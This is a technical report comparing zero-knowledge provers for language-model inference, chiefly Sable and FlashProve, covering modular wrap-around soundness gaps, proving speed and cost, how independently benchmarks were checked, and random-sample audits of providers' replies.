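### When a false equation holds modulo the prime

Sable does its arithmetic modulo 2,130,706,433, a prime just under $2^{31}$. The product of two 8-bit integers is below $2^{14}$ in size, so a sum of $2^{15}$ such products stays below $2^{29}$, about a quarter of the prime. However, the rounding steps multiply numbers by further powers of two, and the results can easily exceed the prime.

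A small example modulo 101 shows why this is dangerous. To prove that 37 divided by 8 is 4 with remainder 5, the prover shows that

$$37=8\times4+5$$

and that the remainder lies between 0 and 7. But 8 × 17 + 2 is 138, which is also 37 modulo 101. A cheating prover could therefore claim that the quotient is 17. The proof needs a second range check, for example that the quotient is at most 11. Then the right-hand side is at most 95 and cannot wrap around.

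Solberg gives a real case from normalization, where the model scales the sum of a vector's squares by a power of two to bring it into the range of a table. If the sum is 130,050, the honest prover divides by 4. A cheating prover could multiply by $2^{14}$ instead, because

$$130{,}050\times2^{14}=2{,}130{,}706{,}433+32{,}767,$$

and the remainder, 32,767, lies in the table's range. The proof would then treat the vector as far shorter than it is, and the normalized result would be 256 times too large. Sable blocks this by allowing the multiplication only for sums below $2^{16}$.

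Every relation in Sable has an integer bound of this kind, and some of these bounds are only about 10 per cent below the prime. During development, a random search found false values that an earlier version of one rounding check could have accepted. The test suite now includes forged proofs that exploit such gaps, and the verifier rejects them. zkLLM's 255-bit field is large enough that wrap-around hardly arises, but its arithmetic is much slower. Unlike FlashProve, Sable has no machine-checked proof of its protocol, so users have to trust a long list of bounds derived by hand.

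### More lookups than the prime

Sable checks its ranges and roundings with LogUp-GKR, which is reliable only if the number of lookups stays below the prime. Otherwise a prover could repeat a false value until its fractions cancel out.

Small computations stay far below this limit, but a 4,096-token proof of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, makes 108 billion lookups, about 50 times Sable's prime. A 16,384-token proof makes 720 billion.

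Sable therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most $2^{30}$, about half the prime, so that no value can occur often enough in a chunk for its count to become zero modulo the prime. Each chunk has its own count of the uses of each table entry. The shorter proof needs 103 chunks and the longer one 726. The verifier adds the chunks' sums with random weights, so errors in different chunks almost never cancel, and a single GKR proof over the table covers all the chunks.

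### Forward to commit, backward to prove

The 16,384-token proof involves about 600 billion committed numbers. Its intermediate data would take up several terabytes, but the graphics card has 96 gigabytes of memory. Sable's prover avoids storing the data by going through the model twice, one layer at a time.

Sable's prover first runs the model forward from the prompt. In each layer, it computes the intermediate values, commits to them, counts the table entries used, and discards everything except the token vectors that enter the next layer. For 16,384 tokens, those vectors take less than 30 gigabytes across all 64 layers, so they fit in main memory.

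The prover must commit to every value in the model before it proves any layer, because it must not know the random $X$ in LogUp-GKR's fractions until then. After the last layer, it hashes all the commitments to get $X$. It then works backward from the output, as in GKR, recomputing each layer from the stored vectors and using sumchecks to turn claims about the layer's output into claims about its input, its weights and its other committed values. Sable saves work by merging the zerocheck for a set of columns and the last step of their LogUp-GKR proof into one sumcheck.

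At the end, the prover rebuilds every layer once more to open the commitments at the positions the verifier tests. These rebuilds add little time. At 4,096 tokens, recomputing a layer's values takes 42 milliseconds, or less than 3 seconds for the whole model.

### Speed and price

Solberg tested three models on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card for workstations and servers. Each text ended with 16 generated tokens. Sizes are in MiB (about 5 per cent larger than a megabyte), and checking times are for one processor core.

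| Model | Tokens | Proving | Proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 239 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 122 s | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 × 4,096 | 486 s | 298 MiB | 36 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 669 s | 477 MiB | 56 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 85 s | 106 MiB | 20 s |
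| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 × 4,096 | 182 s | 153 MiB | 23 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 266 s | 220 MiB | 30 s |

The times exclude about 24 minutes of compiling code on a new machine and the commitment to the weights, which a provider makes once per model and text length. For Qwen2.5-32B, one long text takes 1.6 times as long as four short ones with the same total length, because it has about four times as many attention scores, each of which requires a committed number and a lookup. A text of 32,768 tokens does not fit on the card.

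For Qwen2.5-32B, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model in Solberg's own software. A provider would probably compare proving time with the speed of the software it runs today. The 4,096-token proof takes about 90 times as long as running the model in SGLang with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). Longer replies narrow the gap somewhat. With 32 requests at once, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, SGLang needs about 1.4 seconds per request. At Sable's best rate, a proof of that length would take about 70 seconds, or 50 times as long.

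If the card rents for $2.50 an hour, the 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, or 4.4 cents per text when four texts of that length are proved together. The 16,384-token proof costs 28 cents.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses 8 of 128 experts in each layer, so each token uses only 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters. The prover marks the chosen experts and identifies the lowest-scoring one. It then proves that it marked exactly eight, that none of them scores below that one, and that no other expert scores above it. Ties go to the expert with the lower number. Although each token uses about a tenth as many parameters as in Qwen2.5-32B, the 4,096-token proof takes only 8 per cent less time, partly because it must still cover attention and the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights. The overhead for this model is 17 times Solberg's serving software, which looks low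 only because that software generates the model's tokens slowly. Compared with reading the prompt alone, the ratio is 41.

A newer prover, Attestable, may be slightly faster. According to noze, Attestable's developers report 53 tokens per second for one text of about 16,000 tokens and 77 for four texts of about 4,000, using Gemma 4 31B on an H100. Sable's rates for Qwen2.5-32B are 41 and 65. Attestable's proofs are also much smaller, at 4 to 8 MiB, and take less than a second to check. Its developers have not named the proof system or said how much memory it needs, so it is hard to tell how they achieve these results.

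### What exact arithmetic does to the answers

The integer model is slightly worse than the 16-bit original. Solberg measured perplexity and next-token agreement on Wikipedia articles, and tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Model | Perplexity | Same next token | MMLU score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | up 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2 → 81.8 | 88.6 → 88.0 |
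| Qwen3-32B | up 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8 → 80.4 | 93.9 → 92.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | up 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6 → 78.0 | 92.7 → 91.4 |

Ordinary 8-bit versions lose much less. An FP8 version of Qwen2.5-32B has only 0.7 per cent higher perplexity than the original, agrees with it on 95.5 per cent of next tokens, and scores 0.2 points lower on MMLU. The customer receives the integer model's own output, so Sable does not reject honest replies when that model disagrees with the original. But the integer model is somewhat weaker than the one the developer released.

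To find the cause, Solberg made individual steps more precise. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys removed 37 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's excess perplexity, whereas a more exact softmax or activation function made almost no difference. The source of the other 63 per cent is unknown. The 12-bit queries and keys would produce scores too large for the exponential table, and Solberg estimates that handling them would add 30 per cent to the proving time at 4,096 tokens and 68 per cent at 16,384.

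Dividing the available precision better between queries and keys can avoid some of the loss. In the Qwen3 models, this removed 23 per cent of the excess for the dense model and 53 per cent for the mixture of experts. It changed only a few constants, so the proofs took no more work. Solberg did not apply it to Qwen2.5-32B.

Perplexity also misses some effects of rounding. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers in a rambling step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. Answers in that style were wrong more often in both versions, which explains most of the integer version's lower score.

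The provider must also replace its serving software. On a single request, Solberg's program generates tokens for Qwen2.5-32B about as fast as SGLang with FP8. With 32 requests at once, it produces 213 tokens per second, including the time to read the prompts, while SGLang produces 366.

### Why it only suits auditors for now

Sable is not zero-knowledge, so a provider that used it with a secret model would eventually reveal the model's weights. Each proof opens the encoded weights at 153 random places, and any half of an encoded column is enough to work out the rest. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight. One card could produce that many 4,096-token proofs in three weeks. A proof that covers several texts also exposes all of them to whoever checks it, so a provider can't combine requests from different customers to get the lower price.

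The proofs are large because the prover must open every committed column at each test position. The shortest Qwen2.5-32B proof has about 32,600 columns, and opening four numbers from each at 153 positions takes up 76 of its 135 MiB. An auditor can download a file of that size, but it is too large for a provider to attach to every chat message.

Solberg puts the soundness error at about $2^{-103}$ for each attempt by a cheating prover. This figure relies partly on a puzzle that the prover must solve, using about a billion hashes, before it learns the test positions. It also relies on an argument about the commitment scheme that combines several published theorems, and Solberg knows of no single theorem that covers the combination.

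Recursion is meant to fix both the size and the missing secrecy. To make the verifier easier to prove, Solberg has cut its hashing from 17.8 million steps to 4.2 million and built a circuit that proves those steps, which should add about 5.5 seconds to a 4,096-token proof. The circuits for the rest of the verifier's arithmetic, and the outer layers that would hide the weights, do not exist yet.

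## How independently the benchmarks have been checked

Almost every published speed for these provers comes from the people who built them. They choose the model, the length of the text, the machine and the rival to compare with, and each choice can change a ratio tenfold, even if the measurements are correct. Public code makes the results easier to trust because outsiders can repeat the tests. Results are more credible still if outsiders have done so, especially those with no prover of their own to promote.

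### Badges, code and outside timings

Some conferences have a committee that examines the code and data behind an accepted paper, known as its *artifact*, and awards badges. USENIX Security's *Badges* says that every paper accepted at that conference must now earn the "Artifacts Available" badge, which certifies a permanent public copy. The more advanced badges, for working software and for reproducible results, are optional, according to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*. The badge for reproducible results matters most for speed claims. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* explains that this badge means independent evaluators used the artifact to reproduce a paper's key claims.

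zkGPT appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, so it had to qualify for the availability badge. It is unclear whether it also earned an optional one, or whether zkLLM and DeepProve, which appeared at the CCS conference, earned any. Wang and colleagues list zkAgent as still under review. FlashProve and Sable came out in November 2026, too recently for a conference committee to have examined them.

| System | Main timings by | Public code | Known timings by others |
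|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | its designers | yes | two rival groups |
| zkGPT | its designers | yes | a rival, Wang and colleagues |
| DeepProve | its designers | yes | Xia and colleagues |
| zkAgent | its designers | none known | none |
| zkPyTorch and Expander | Polyhedra | Expander | Xia and colleagues, for Expander |
| EZKL | its developers | yes | a rival, Lagrange Labs |
| JSTprove | its designers | yes | none |
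| VerInf | its developers | yes | none |
| FlashProve | Anthropic and partners | yes | none |
| FlashProve-Next | Song | yes | none |
| Sable | Solberg | yes | none |
| Attestable | the company | no | none |

The general-purpose systems are in much the same position. The main timings for HyperPlonk, Binius and Jolt also came from their designers.

### Rivals as testers

Rivals have good reason to look for weaknesses in someone else's prover but little incentive to tune it. The timings they publish are still useful if their test resembles the original.

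Qu and colleagues ran zkLLM on GPT-2 with an A100 graphics card and reported 15.8 seconds to prove and 0.54 seconds to check. This shows that zkLLM's code works outside its designers' laboratory, but it does not test the designers' published times, because they never used GPT-2. The closest model in their tests, OPT-125M, took 74 seconds to prove and 0.34 seconds to check with 2,048 tokens. Solberg leaves the GPT-2 times out of his normalized comparison because they were reported without a token count. Times for the same model are available for LLaMa-2-7B, on which a rival measured zkLLM at 388 seconds, well below the designers' 620. Newer hardware or code could explain the difference.

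Qu and colleagues claim in their abstract that zkGPT is 185 times faster than ZKML and 279 times faster than a system by Hao and colleagues, but the two ratios rest on different kinds of evidence. Qu and colleagues ran ZKML themselves with 32 threads, and it took 4,026 seconds, compared with 21.8 for zkGPT. The code for the other system was not public, so they added up the times printed in its paper, which came to 6,096 seconds. The second ratio therefore compares times from different machines.

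zkGPT then became the baseline in its turn. Wang and colleagues report that checking a 512-token transcript takes 4,361 seconds with zkGPT and 0.42 seconds with zkAgent, a ratio of 10,384. Spread over 512 separate proofs, zkGPT's total is 8.5 seconds per proof, whereas its designers measured 0.35. The proving time implied by zkAgent's 767-fold speedup is 307 seconds per proof, compared with the designers' 21.8.

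Longer texts account for much of this. A transcript built up one token at a time has an average length of about 256 tokens, eight times the 32 in zkGPT's own test. Padding each length to a power of two raises the factor to nearly 11, and the work for attention grows faster than the length, so a 14-fold increase in proving time is plausible. The 24-fold increase in checking time is harder to explain, because the work of checking zkGPT's polynomial commitment grows only with the square root of the data size. A different machine or an unfavourable setting may be responsible, so the 10,384-fold ratio needs a second test before anyone relies on it.

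### The nearest thing to a neutral test

Xia and colleagues come closest to neutral testers, since they timed both DeepProve and Expander, which belong to competing companies. Their DeepProve runs on a graphics card work out to 14 tokens per minute for a 64-token text and 48 for a 1,024-token text, compared with the 174 for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 that Gailly and colleagues report. Part of the gap may come from differences in timing, because DeepProve's own timer starts only after the server has run the integer model, and text length also matters. Still, a customer who planned around the published rate could get half of it or less.

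Lagrange Labs calls its benchmarks "reproducible" and runs a public dashboard of live proofs. The code's README, by Gailly and colleagues, points to a tutorial for repeating the language-model tests. Both help with checking, but the dashboard belongs to the company that sells the proofs. The release's headline also gives a total of more than 12 million proofs. At the published rate, one desktop computer would need about 67 years to produce that many 512-token proofs of GPT-2, so most were probably for much smaller models.

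No neutral party is known to have re-run the FlashProve or Sable benchmarks, and the only known outside timings for EZKL come from a competitor. FlashProve's code is public under the Apache licence, according to Pogorelec, and Sable's is public under the MIT licence. Each prover runs on a single rented graphics card, so an outside test would probably take a few hours and cost little.

The many mentions of FlashProve's speed all come from one set of measurements by Anthropic, which no one has yet repeated independently. Song did not run FlashProve, but quotes its overhead as 71 to 93 times, close to the 72 and 94 in other reports. Solberg also takes FlashProve's times from Anthropic.

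Sable has no independent timings either, but Solberg reports repeated runs, and the README lists the command behind each table. Three timed proofs of a 4,096-token text with Qwen2.5-32B took 92.47, 92.44 and 92.47 seconds. Three runs that each proved four such texts with Qwen3-32B took 462, 482 and 512 seconds, and Solberg says he did not find the reason for the spread.

Before building the prover, he had also estimated its speed from the amount of data and the capacity of the hardware. His data estimate was within 5 per cent of the final amount, but the real proofs took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as predicted. Finally, he ran parts of Succinct's graphics-card library on the same card. One layer of LogUp-GKR with about 17 million fractions took 3.5 milliseconds with Succinct's code and 3.3 with his. A product sumcheck took 1.2 milliseconds with Succinct's code and 1.5 with his. These checks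 make a large error in the headline times unlikely, but they don't replace an independent run.

### Why zkVMs are easier to compare

The makers of zkVMs also publish their own timings, but they share a common test on Ethproofs, a public website where competing teams post proofs of Ethereum blocks along with their proving times. They all prove the same blocks, which none of them chose, and Ethereum's rules allow only one correct result for each block.

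Outsiders can also check proving speed on new blocks. Nobody can start to prove a block before it exists, so a proof that appears ten seconds after the block took at most ten seconds. The proof does not show how many graphics cards the team used, so outsiders still rely on the team's word for the hardware and the cost.

A similar leaderboard for language models could publish a prompt at an unpredictable moment and wait for proofs of the reply. The organisers would first have to agree on what counts as the reply. FlashProve and Sable convert models to integers differently, so they could produce different tokens from the same original weights, each correct for its own integer model. The organisers would also have to fix the length of the text, the method of choosing tokens and whether the proof must hide the weights, because otherwise an entry might be fastest only because it proved less.

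### Picoseconds per parameter and token

Solberg makes provers easier to compare by dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For zkLLM's largest LLaMa-2 test, this gives

$$\frac{803\ \text{s}}{13\times10^9\times2{,}048}\approx30.2\times10^{-12}\ \text{s},$$

or 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A model with a billion parameters and a text of 1,000 tokens make a trillion pairs of a parameter and a token. The number of picoseconds is therefore also the number of seconds that a proof of that size would take if time scaled perfectly.

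In the table below, the figures for LLaMa-2-13B, FlashProve's batch of 24 and Sable come from Solberg. The others are calculated from the designers' published times. For mixture-of-experts models, parameter counts include only the parameters used for each token.

| Prover and model | Hardware | Picoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, GPT-2 | Ryzen 9 desktop processor | 2,780 |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | Ryzen 9 desktop processor | 2,580 |
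| zkLLM, OPT-125M | A100 | 289 |
| zkLLM, LLaMa-2-13B | A100 | 30.2 |
| FlashProve, Maverick, 1 request | H100 | 3.5 |
| FlashProve, Maverick, 24 requests | H100 | 0.56 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 3.36–6.27 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.48–0.75 |

DeepProve's GPT-2 figure is 0.345 seconds per token (174 tokens per minute) divided by 124 million parameters. It is about 5,000 times FlashProve's best figure, but the two figures don't compare the cryptography alone, because DeepProve ran on a desktop processor and GPT-2 has 130 times fewer parameters than Maverick uses per token.

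Small models score poorly on this measure whichever prover is used. zkLLM needs almost ten times as many picoseconds for OPT-125M as for LLaMa-2-13B, on the same card and the same length of text. DeepProve's figure for GPT-2 is only about ten times as high as zkLLM's for OPT-125M, a model of nearly the same size. The difference between a desktop processor and an A100 could account for that entire gap.

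Batching alone changes FlashProve's figure sixfold, and the choice of denominator matters even more. Counting all of Maverick's 400.7 billion parameters would lower the best figure from 0.56 to 0.023 picoseconds for the same proof and proving time. Counting only the active parameters is fairer, but it makes Sable's mixture of experts look slow because much of the prover's work does not shrink with the number of active parameters.

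The measure also doesn't adjust for differences in hardware. On Qwen2.5-32B, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, but its card has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as zkLLM's A100. If speed grew in proportion to the number of cores, adjusting for them would leave Sable 11 to 18 times faster, and adjusting for its newer card's higher clock speed would narrow the gap further. Unlike Sable, zkLLM also hides the weights.

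The results for FlashProve and for Sable on its dense model are too close to show which has the better prover. FlashProve hides the model's weights, while Sable covers whole replies and texts up to 16 times as long as FlashProve's, in which attention accounts for about half the work. Nobody has measured what it would take to hide the weights in Sable or handle longer texts in FlashProve.

### One proof, three overheads

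The prover overhead, the other common headline figure, depends on how fast the model runs without proving. In Song's measurements, an early version of FlashProve-Next took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card to prove a 152-token exchange with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters. Song divides this by the 3.84 seconds a reference program took to run the same request without proving, which gives an overhead of about 1,000.

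The exchange contained 126 generated tokens, so the reference program produced about 33 tokens per second. The serving program vLLM is much faster on the same card, especially when it handles many requests at once. If we ignore the short prompt, the overhead of the same proof would be roughly as follows.

| Baseline | Tokens per second | Prover overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program, one request | 33 | 1,000 |
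| vLLM, one request | 356 | 11,000 |
| vLLM, 32 requests at once | 8,468 | 260,000 |

The last row is the most relevant to a provider with many customers, because it shows how much ordinary inference the card could have run in the time it took to make the proof. Song's newer prover is considerably faster, but its overhead depends just as much on the baseline.

Sable's overhead likewise rises from 50 to about 90 when the baseline changes from Solberg's own serving program to SGLang. Comparing Sable's 50 with FlashProve's 94 would therefore unfairly favour Sable, since FlashProve's baseline is an optimised server that only processes the input text, while Sable's is a less optimised one that also generates 16 tokens.

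Some published performance ratios do not match the published times, and comparisons between systems are not always independent. Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Intelligence*, compared six proof systems, including Groth16, Halo2 and zkCNN, on the same set of simple neural networks, much as a neutral tester would. But they worked for Modulus Labs, a company in the field, and concluded by arguing for a custom prover.

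For one small network, Cao and colleagues give 0.008 seconds for the ordinary computation and 0.6 seconds for proving it by zkCNN's method, and call this a blowup on the order of 1,000 times. noze points out that the ratio of those times is 75 and found the same ratio in the paper's cost equations, although recalculating them gave absolute times that differed by a factor of ten. The correct figure for that network therefore appears to be 75, but it is weak evidence of the cost for a transformer. The paper was published in January 2023 and added to a cryptography archive only in May 2026, so a reader could easily mistake its numbers for current ones.

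### Speeds that nobody can repeat

Attestable, a start-up, announced 20 million dollars in funding on 11 August 2026. According to noze, the announcement said that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and that the company had solved the problem. Attestable reports speeds for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 of 53 tokens per second for a single long text and 77 for a batch of four shorter ones, and calls them "alpha results".

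These speeds correspond to about 0.61 and 0.42 picoseconds per parameter per token. Sable, whose code is public, reached 0.75 and 0.48 on similar lengths of text three months later, so the claimed speeds are at least plausible. But as of 12 August the company had released nothing that would let an outsider repeat the test. It had not named its proof system, its field or the number of random tests the verifier makes.

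Those details determine how much security a fast proof provides. Attestable's proofs are much smaller than Sable's. A better design can make proofs smaller, but so can having the verifier make fewer tests. In Sable's shortest Qwen2.5-32B proof, the verifier makes 153 tests, each of which opens four values in every committed column, and these values take up 76 of the 135 MiB. Halving the number of tests would save about 38 MiB but greatly increase a cheating prover's chance of success. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, meaning an attack should take about $2^{100}$ steps, but nobody outside the company can check that without the parameters.

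The company also describes its system's limits inconsistently. In its technical post, it first lists two, the 16,000-token window and the conversion of matrix products to integers, but later calls the integer conversion the only limitation. Gemma 4 31B itself accepts up to 256,000 tokens.

Some other published times are projections. Tests of NanoZK, another system in noze's review, covered complete proofs of a transformer block only for token vectors with up to 128 entries. The published time of 68 seconds for vectors of 768 entries, the size in GPT-2, is extrapolated from those tests and includes an assumed speedup from a graphics card. This extrapolation is risky because, in NanoZK's tests of attention alone, the proving time rose from 0.9 to 184 seconds as the vectors grew from 16 to 256 entries, about 200 times as long for vectors 16 times the size.

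### Speed tests do not test soundness

A benchmark uses an honest prover, so it cannot test whether a dishonest one could get a false statement accepted. Forgetting a range check would even improve the result, because the prover would have less work to do. The known flaws in language-model provers were found in other ways.

Lim and Yong found the loose normalization check in DeepProve when they built their own system on its code. Solberg himself found weak points in Sable's arithmetic, and Sable's final version adds two range lookups per layer to close gaps where a number could wrap around the prime. Lim and Yong could find the DeepProve problem because the code was public, and public code for Sable would let others look for remaining gaps.

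Song found the opposite fault, one that would make an honest provider fail. FlashProve-Next allows a limited rounding error at each step of the model. PyTorch, the software that ran the model, adds up long sums in a less precise way by default. In two types of matrix product, this pushed 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows over the limit, with errors up to 31 times the permitted size. Switching to more precise sums and a more precise final step reduced vLLM's throughput by 1 to 3 per cent. Song had tested only two small models at that stage, and the problem depended on a single software setting, so other combinations of model, hardware and software need their own tests.

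Both Solberg and Song also test their verifiers with forged proofs, which the verifiers reject. Such tests are useful, but they cover only the attacks the designer thought of.

zkVMs have had more scrutiny from outside. zkSecurity audited OpenVM's new proof system, and Nethermind Security and the Ethereum Foundation worked with Succinct on SP1's constraints. Researchers have also built general tools for finding faults. secartifacts, a site that records artifact evaluations at security conferences, lists *Arguzz*, which tests zkVMs for two kinds of bug: accepting false proofs and failing on honest computations.

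No comparable outside audit of DeepProve, FlashProve or Sable is known. FlashProve's Lean proofs do not replace one, because people still have to confirm that the theorems match the running system. In 2025 cryptographers demonstrated an attack on GKR-type proofs made non-interactive with the Fiat-Shamir transform, so an auditor of any of these provers would have to examine its constraints, its code and how it generates its challenges.

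## What it would cost to prove a frontier model's replies

At FlashProve's overhead, a provider that proved every reply would need 70 to 95 GPUs making proofs for each GPU running the model. Few large services could afford that. Proving a small random sample of replies takes far fewer GPUs and is enough to catch a provider that cheats on a large scale.

Suppose a service runs Llama 4 Maverick and answers ten million requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens of prompt and reply combined. One H100 can prove 111 tokens per second, which gives the following budget.

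| Replies proved | Extra GPU time | H100s making proofs | Substituted replies that give a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 70 to 95 times | 1,066 | 1 |
| 10% | 7 to 9.5 times | 107 | 29 |
| 1% | 70 to 95% | 11 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 7 to 9.5% | 1.1 | 2,995 |

If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the price Solberg uses for Sable's card, FlashProve's proofs cost about $6.20 per million tokens and Sable's proofs cost $11 to $17. Proving 0.1 per cent of replies would therefore add 0.6 to 1.7 cents to the cost of serving a million tokens.

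The percentages in the table are probably too high for a real service, because FlashProve's baseline is a server that only reads text, without generating replies. In Solberg's measurements, the serving program SGLang took about 45 seconds to handle 32 requests, each with 4,096 prompt tokens and 512 reply tokens. Reading the finished texts in one pass would have taken about 16 seconds. If Maverick behaves similarly, FlashProve's overhead relative to the whole service is a factor of 26 to 35, and proving 0.1 per cent of replies adds about 3 per cent to the GPU time. Solberg used a different model and GPU, so these figures are only a rough guide.

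### Auditing a random sample

Suppose each reply has a probability $p$ of entering the sample, independently of the others, and the provider has substituted $k$ replies. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $k=3{,}000$, this is $1-0.999^{3000}$, or 95 per cent. The result does not depend on the total number of replies. For the service above, 3,000 replies are 0.03 per cent of a day's traffic. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model for even 1 per cent of its customers would almost certainly fail an audit of that size on the first day.

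The auditor must draw the sample after the provider has fixed its replies. A provider that knew the sample in advance could run the genuine model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. To prevent this, the provider can put all the day's requests and replies into a Merkle tree and publish the top hash. Each customer can check that their reply is in the tree, which stops the provider from leaving out false replies. The auditor then announces a random number that determines the sample, and the provider has to prove every reply in it, with any missing proof counted as a failure.

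FlashProve suits this procedure because it proves stored text in batches after the replies have gone out. The service above would produce 10,000 proofs a day, totaling 188 gigabytes, and three processor cores could check them within the day. However, the auditor would see the sampled prompts and replies because FlashProve hides only the weights. Customers who object to this could check their own sampled replies instead.

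Sampling is much weaker against an intruder who wants to change a few particular answers. Sampling 0.1 per cent of replies misses a single altered reply 99.9 per cent of the time, and if there are 50 altered replies, it misses all 50 of them 95 per cent of the time. A provider that cheats to save money is easier to deter. If each substitution saves it one cent, cheating loses money on average once the penalty for each detected substitution exceeds $10.

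False alarms would also undermine an audit. If one honest reply in a thousand failed its check, the auditor would see about ten false alarms a day, compared with an average of three failures from 3,000 substitutions. On a floating-point server, FlashProve's strict test would fail honest replies at a far higher rate than one in a thousand. An audit would need either FlashProve's looser test, with a known failure rate for honest replies, or a provider that serves the integer model.

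### Longer texts

FlashProve's tests stop at 1,024 tokens and Sable's at 16,384, far short of the 256,000-token window that noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives for Gemma 4 31B. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 16 times as long has 256 times as many scores.

Sable's three timings for Qwen2.5-32B are enough to estimate the effect. With $n$ as the length in units of 4,096 tokens, a single text takes about

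$$39+41.5\,n+12\,n^2\ \text{seconds}.$$

The first term is the fixed work for each proof, the second is the work on each token, and the third is attention.

| Tokens in one text | Proving time | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (measured) | 6.6 minutes | $0.28 |
| 131,072 | 3.8 hours | $9.50 |
| 262,144 | 14 hours | $36 |
| 1,048,576 | 9 days | $555 |

The formula has three unknowns, so it fits the three measurements exactly, and its times for longer texts are untested extrapolations. They also depend on solving the memory problem, since a text of 32,768 tokens already needs more than the card's 96 gigabytes. Most requests are much shorter than the context window, so the average proving time would rise far less than the times in the last rows.

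The prover overhead need not grow with the length of the text, because attention also slows down ordinary inference. Replacing four texts of 4,096 tokens with one of 16,384 adds 144 seconds to Sable's proof and 4 seconds to the same work in Solberg's serving software. Proving the extra attention therefore takes about 36 times as long as running it, slightly below the ratio for the proof as a whole. The ratio would be higher against a server with faster attention code.

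A change in model design would help more than a faster prover. In *sliding-window attention*, a layer scores each token against only a fixed number of preceding tokens. Solberg notes that some current models use it in most of their layers, which removes most of the scores from the proof. If five of every six layers used a 1,024-token window, the estimate for 262,144 tokens would fall from 14 hours to about three.

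### Larger models and secret weights

FlashProve has shown that 400 billion parameters fit on one machine, but the largest models have several terabytes of weights, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. Committing to Maverick's 232 gigabytes of 4-bit weights takes 39 minutes. At the same rate, committing to 2 terabytes would take five and a half hours, which is tolerable for a step that happens once per model.

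The fixed work in each batch matters more. It takes about 51 seconds for Maverick. If it grew in proportion to the weights, it would take more than seven minutes. A batch of 24 requests would then take ten minutes instead of under four, even if each token used no more parameters than in Maverick. Larger batches would spread this work over more requests but need more memory on the card.

Companies that keep their weights secret also need a proof that hides them. FlashProve hides the weights and is about as fast as Sable on dense models, so secrecy probably does not multiply the cost. Sable would hide them through its planned recursion, whose first layer costs about 10 per cent as much as the main proof in Solberg's cost model. Sable's soundness argument assumes that every committed weight is an integer between −127 and 127. Anyone can check that for an open model, but the provider of a closed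 model would have to prove it once for each release.

### Reasoning, tools and images

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a proof of the answer has to cover them all. If a model reasons for 20,000 tokens and answers in 500, the proof covers 41 times as many tokens as the answer contains. The server also had to generate those tokens, so the proving overhead relative to inference stays about the same or falls.

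Secrecy is the harder problem because FlashProve and Sable both check a proof against the text that the model read and wrote, and many providers hide the model's reasoning from customers. A provider could commit to the hidden tokens and extend zero knowledge to them, but that would require proving a different statement from those the two systems prove now.

An agent's transcript grows with each tool call, and the server repeatedly rereads the earlier parts. zkAgent covers every step with one pass over the final transcript, which works as long as the software only adds text. Many agents shorten their history when the context window fills up. Each shortened version then needs its own pass, because later tokens depend on it instead of the original text.

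The published timings for FlashProve and Sable cover only text. Language models usually process images with a separate encoder, often another transformer, whose output enters the language model as extra token vectors. If the encoder processed as many vectors as it passed on, one with 500 million parameters would add about 3 per cent to the work per token of a model that uses 16 billion. The prover would also need an integer version of the encoder and exact rules for resizing the image. This engineering looks manageable, though nobody has published a measurement at this scale.

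### The integer model is a cost on every reply

Sampling reduces the cost of proofs but not the cost of serving an integer model. A provider that wants exact proofs of the sampled replies has to generate every reply with the integer model, because it doesn't know which ones the auditor will pick.

With 32 requests at once, a provider that switched from SGLang with FP8 to Solberg's serving software would need 72 per cent more GPU time for its whole service. That increase is many times the GPU time needed to prove 0.1 per cent of the replies. Better software may close much of the gap. Solberg's software generates tokens at 79 per cent of SGLang's rate once it has read the prompts, but it takes 2.7 times as long to read them because it handles only two at a time. It is already slightly faster overall than SGLang with the original 16-bit weights, which leave too little memory to run all 32 requests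 together.

The loss of quality is harder to express in money. Sable's integer models do slightly worse on benchmarks than the originals, and a company that competes on those scores may prefer to pay more for computing. FlashProve lets the provider keep its floating-point server, but its check accepts some substituted tokens.

### Cheaper evidence

Several other methods use much less computation to produce evidence about which model wrote a reply. They differ mostly in whom or what the checker has to trust.

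| Evidence | What the checker relies on | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | the chip's maker, its keys and its resistance to attack | secure hardware; no separate proof |
| Re-execution | whoever reruns the model | one pass over the text |
| Activation fingerprints | whoever reruns the model, and a tolerance for rounding | one pass, and a few kilobytes per reply |
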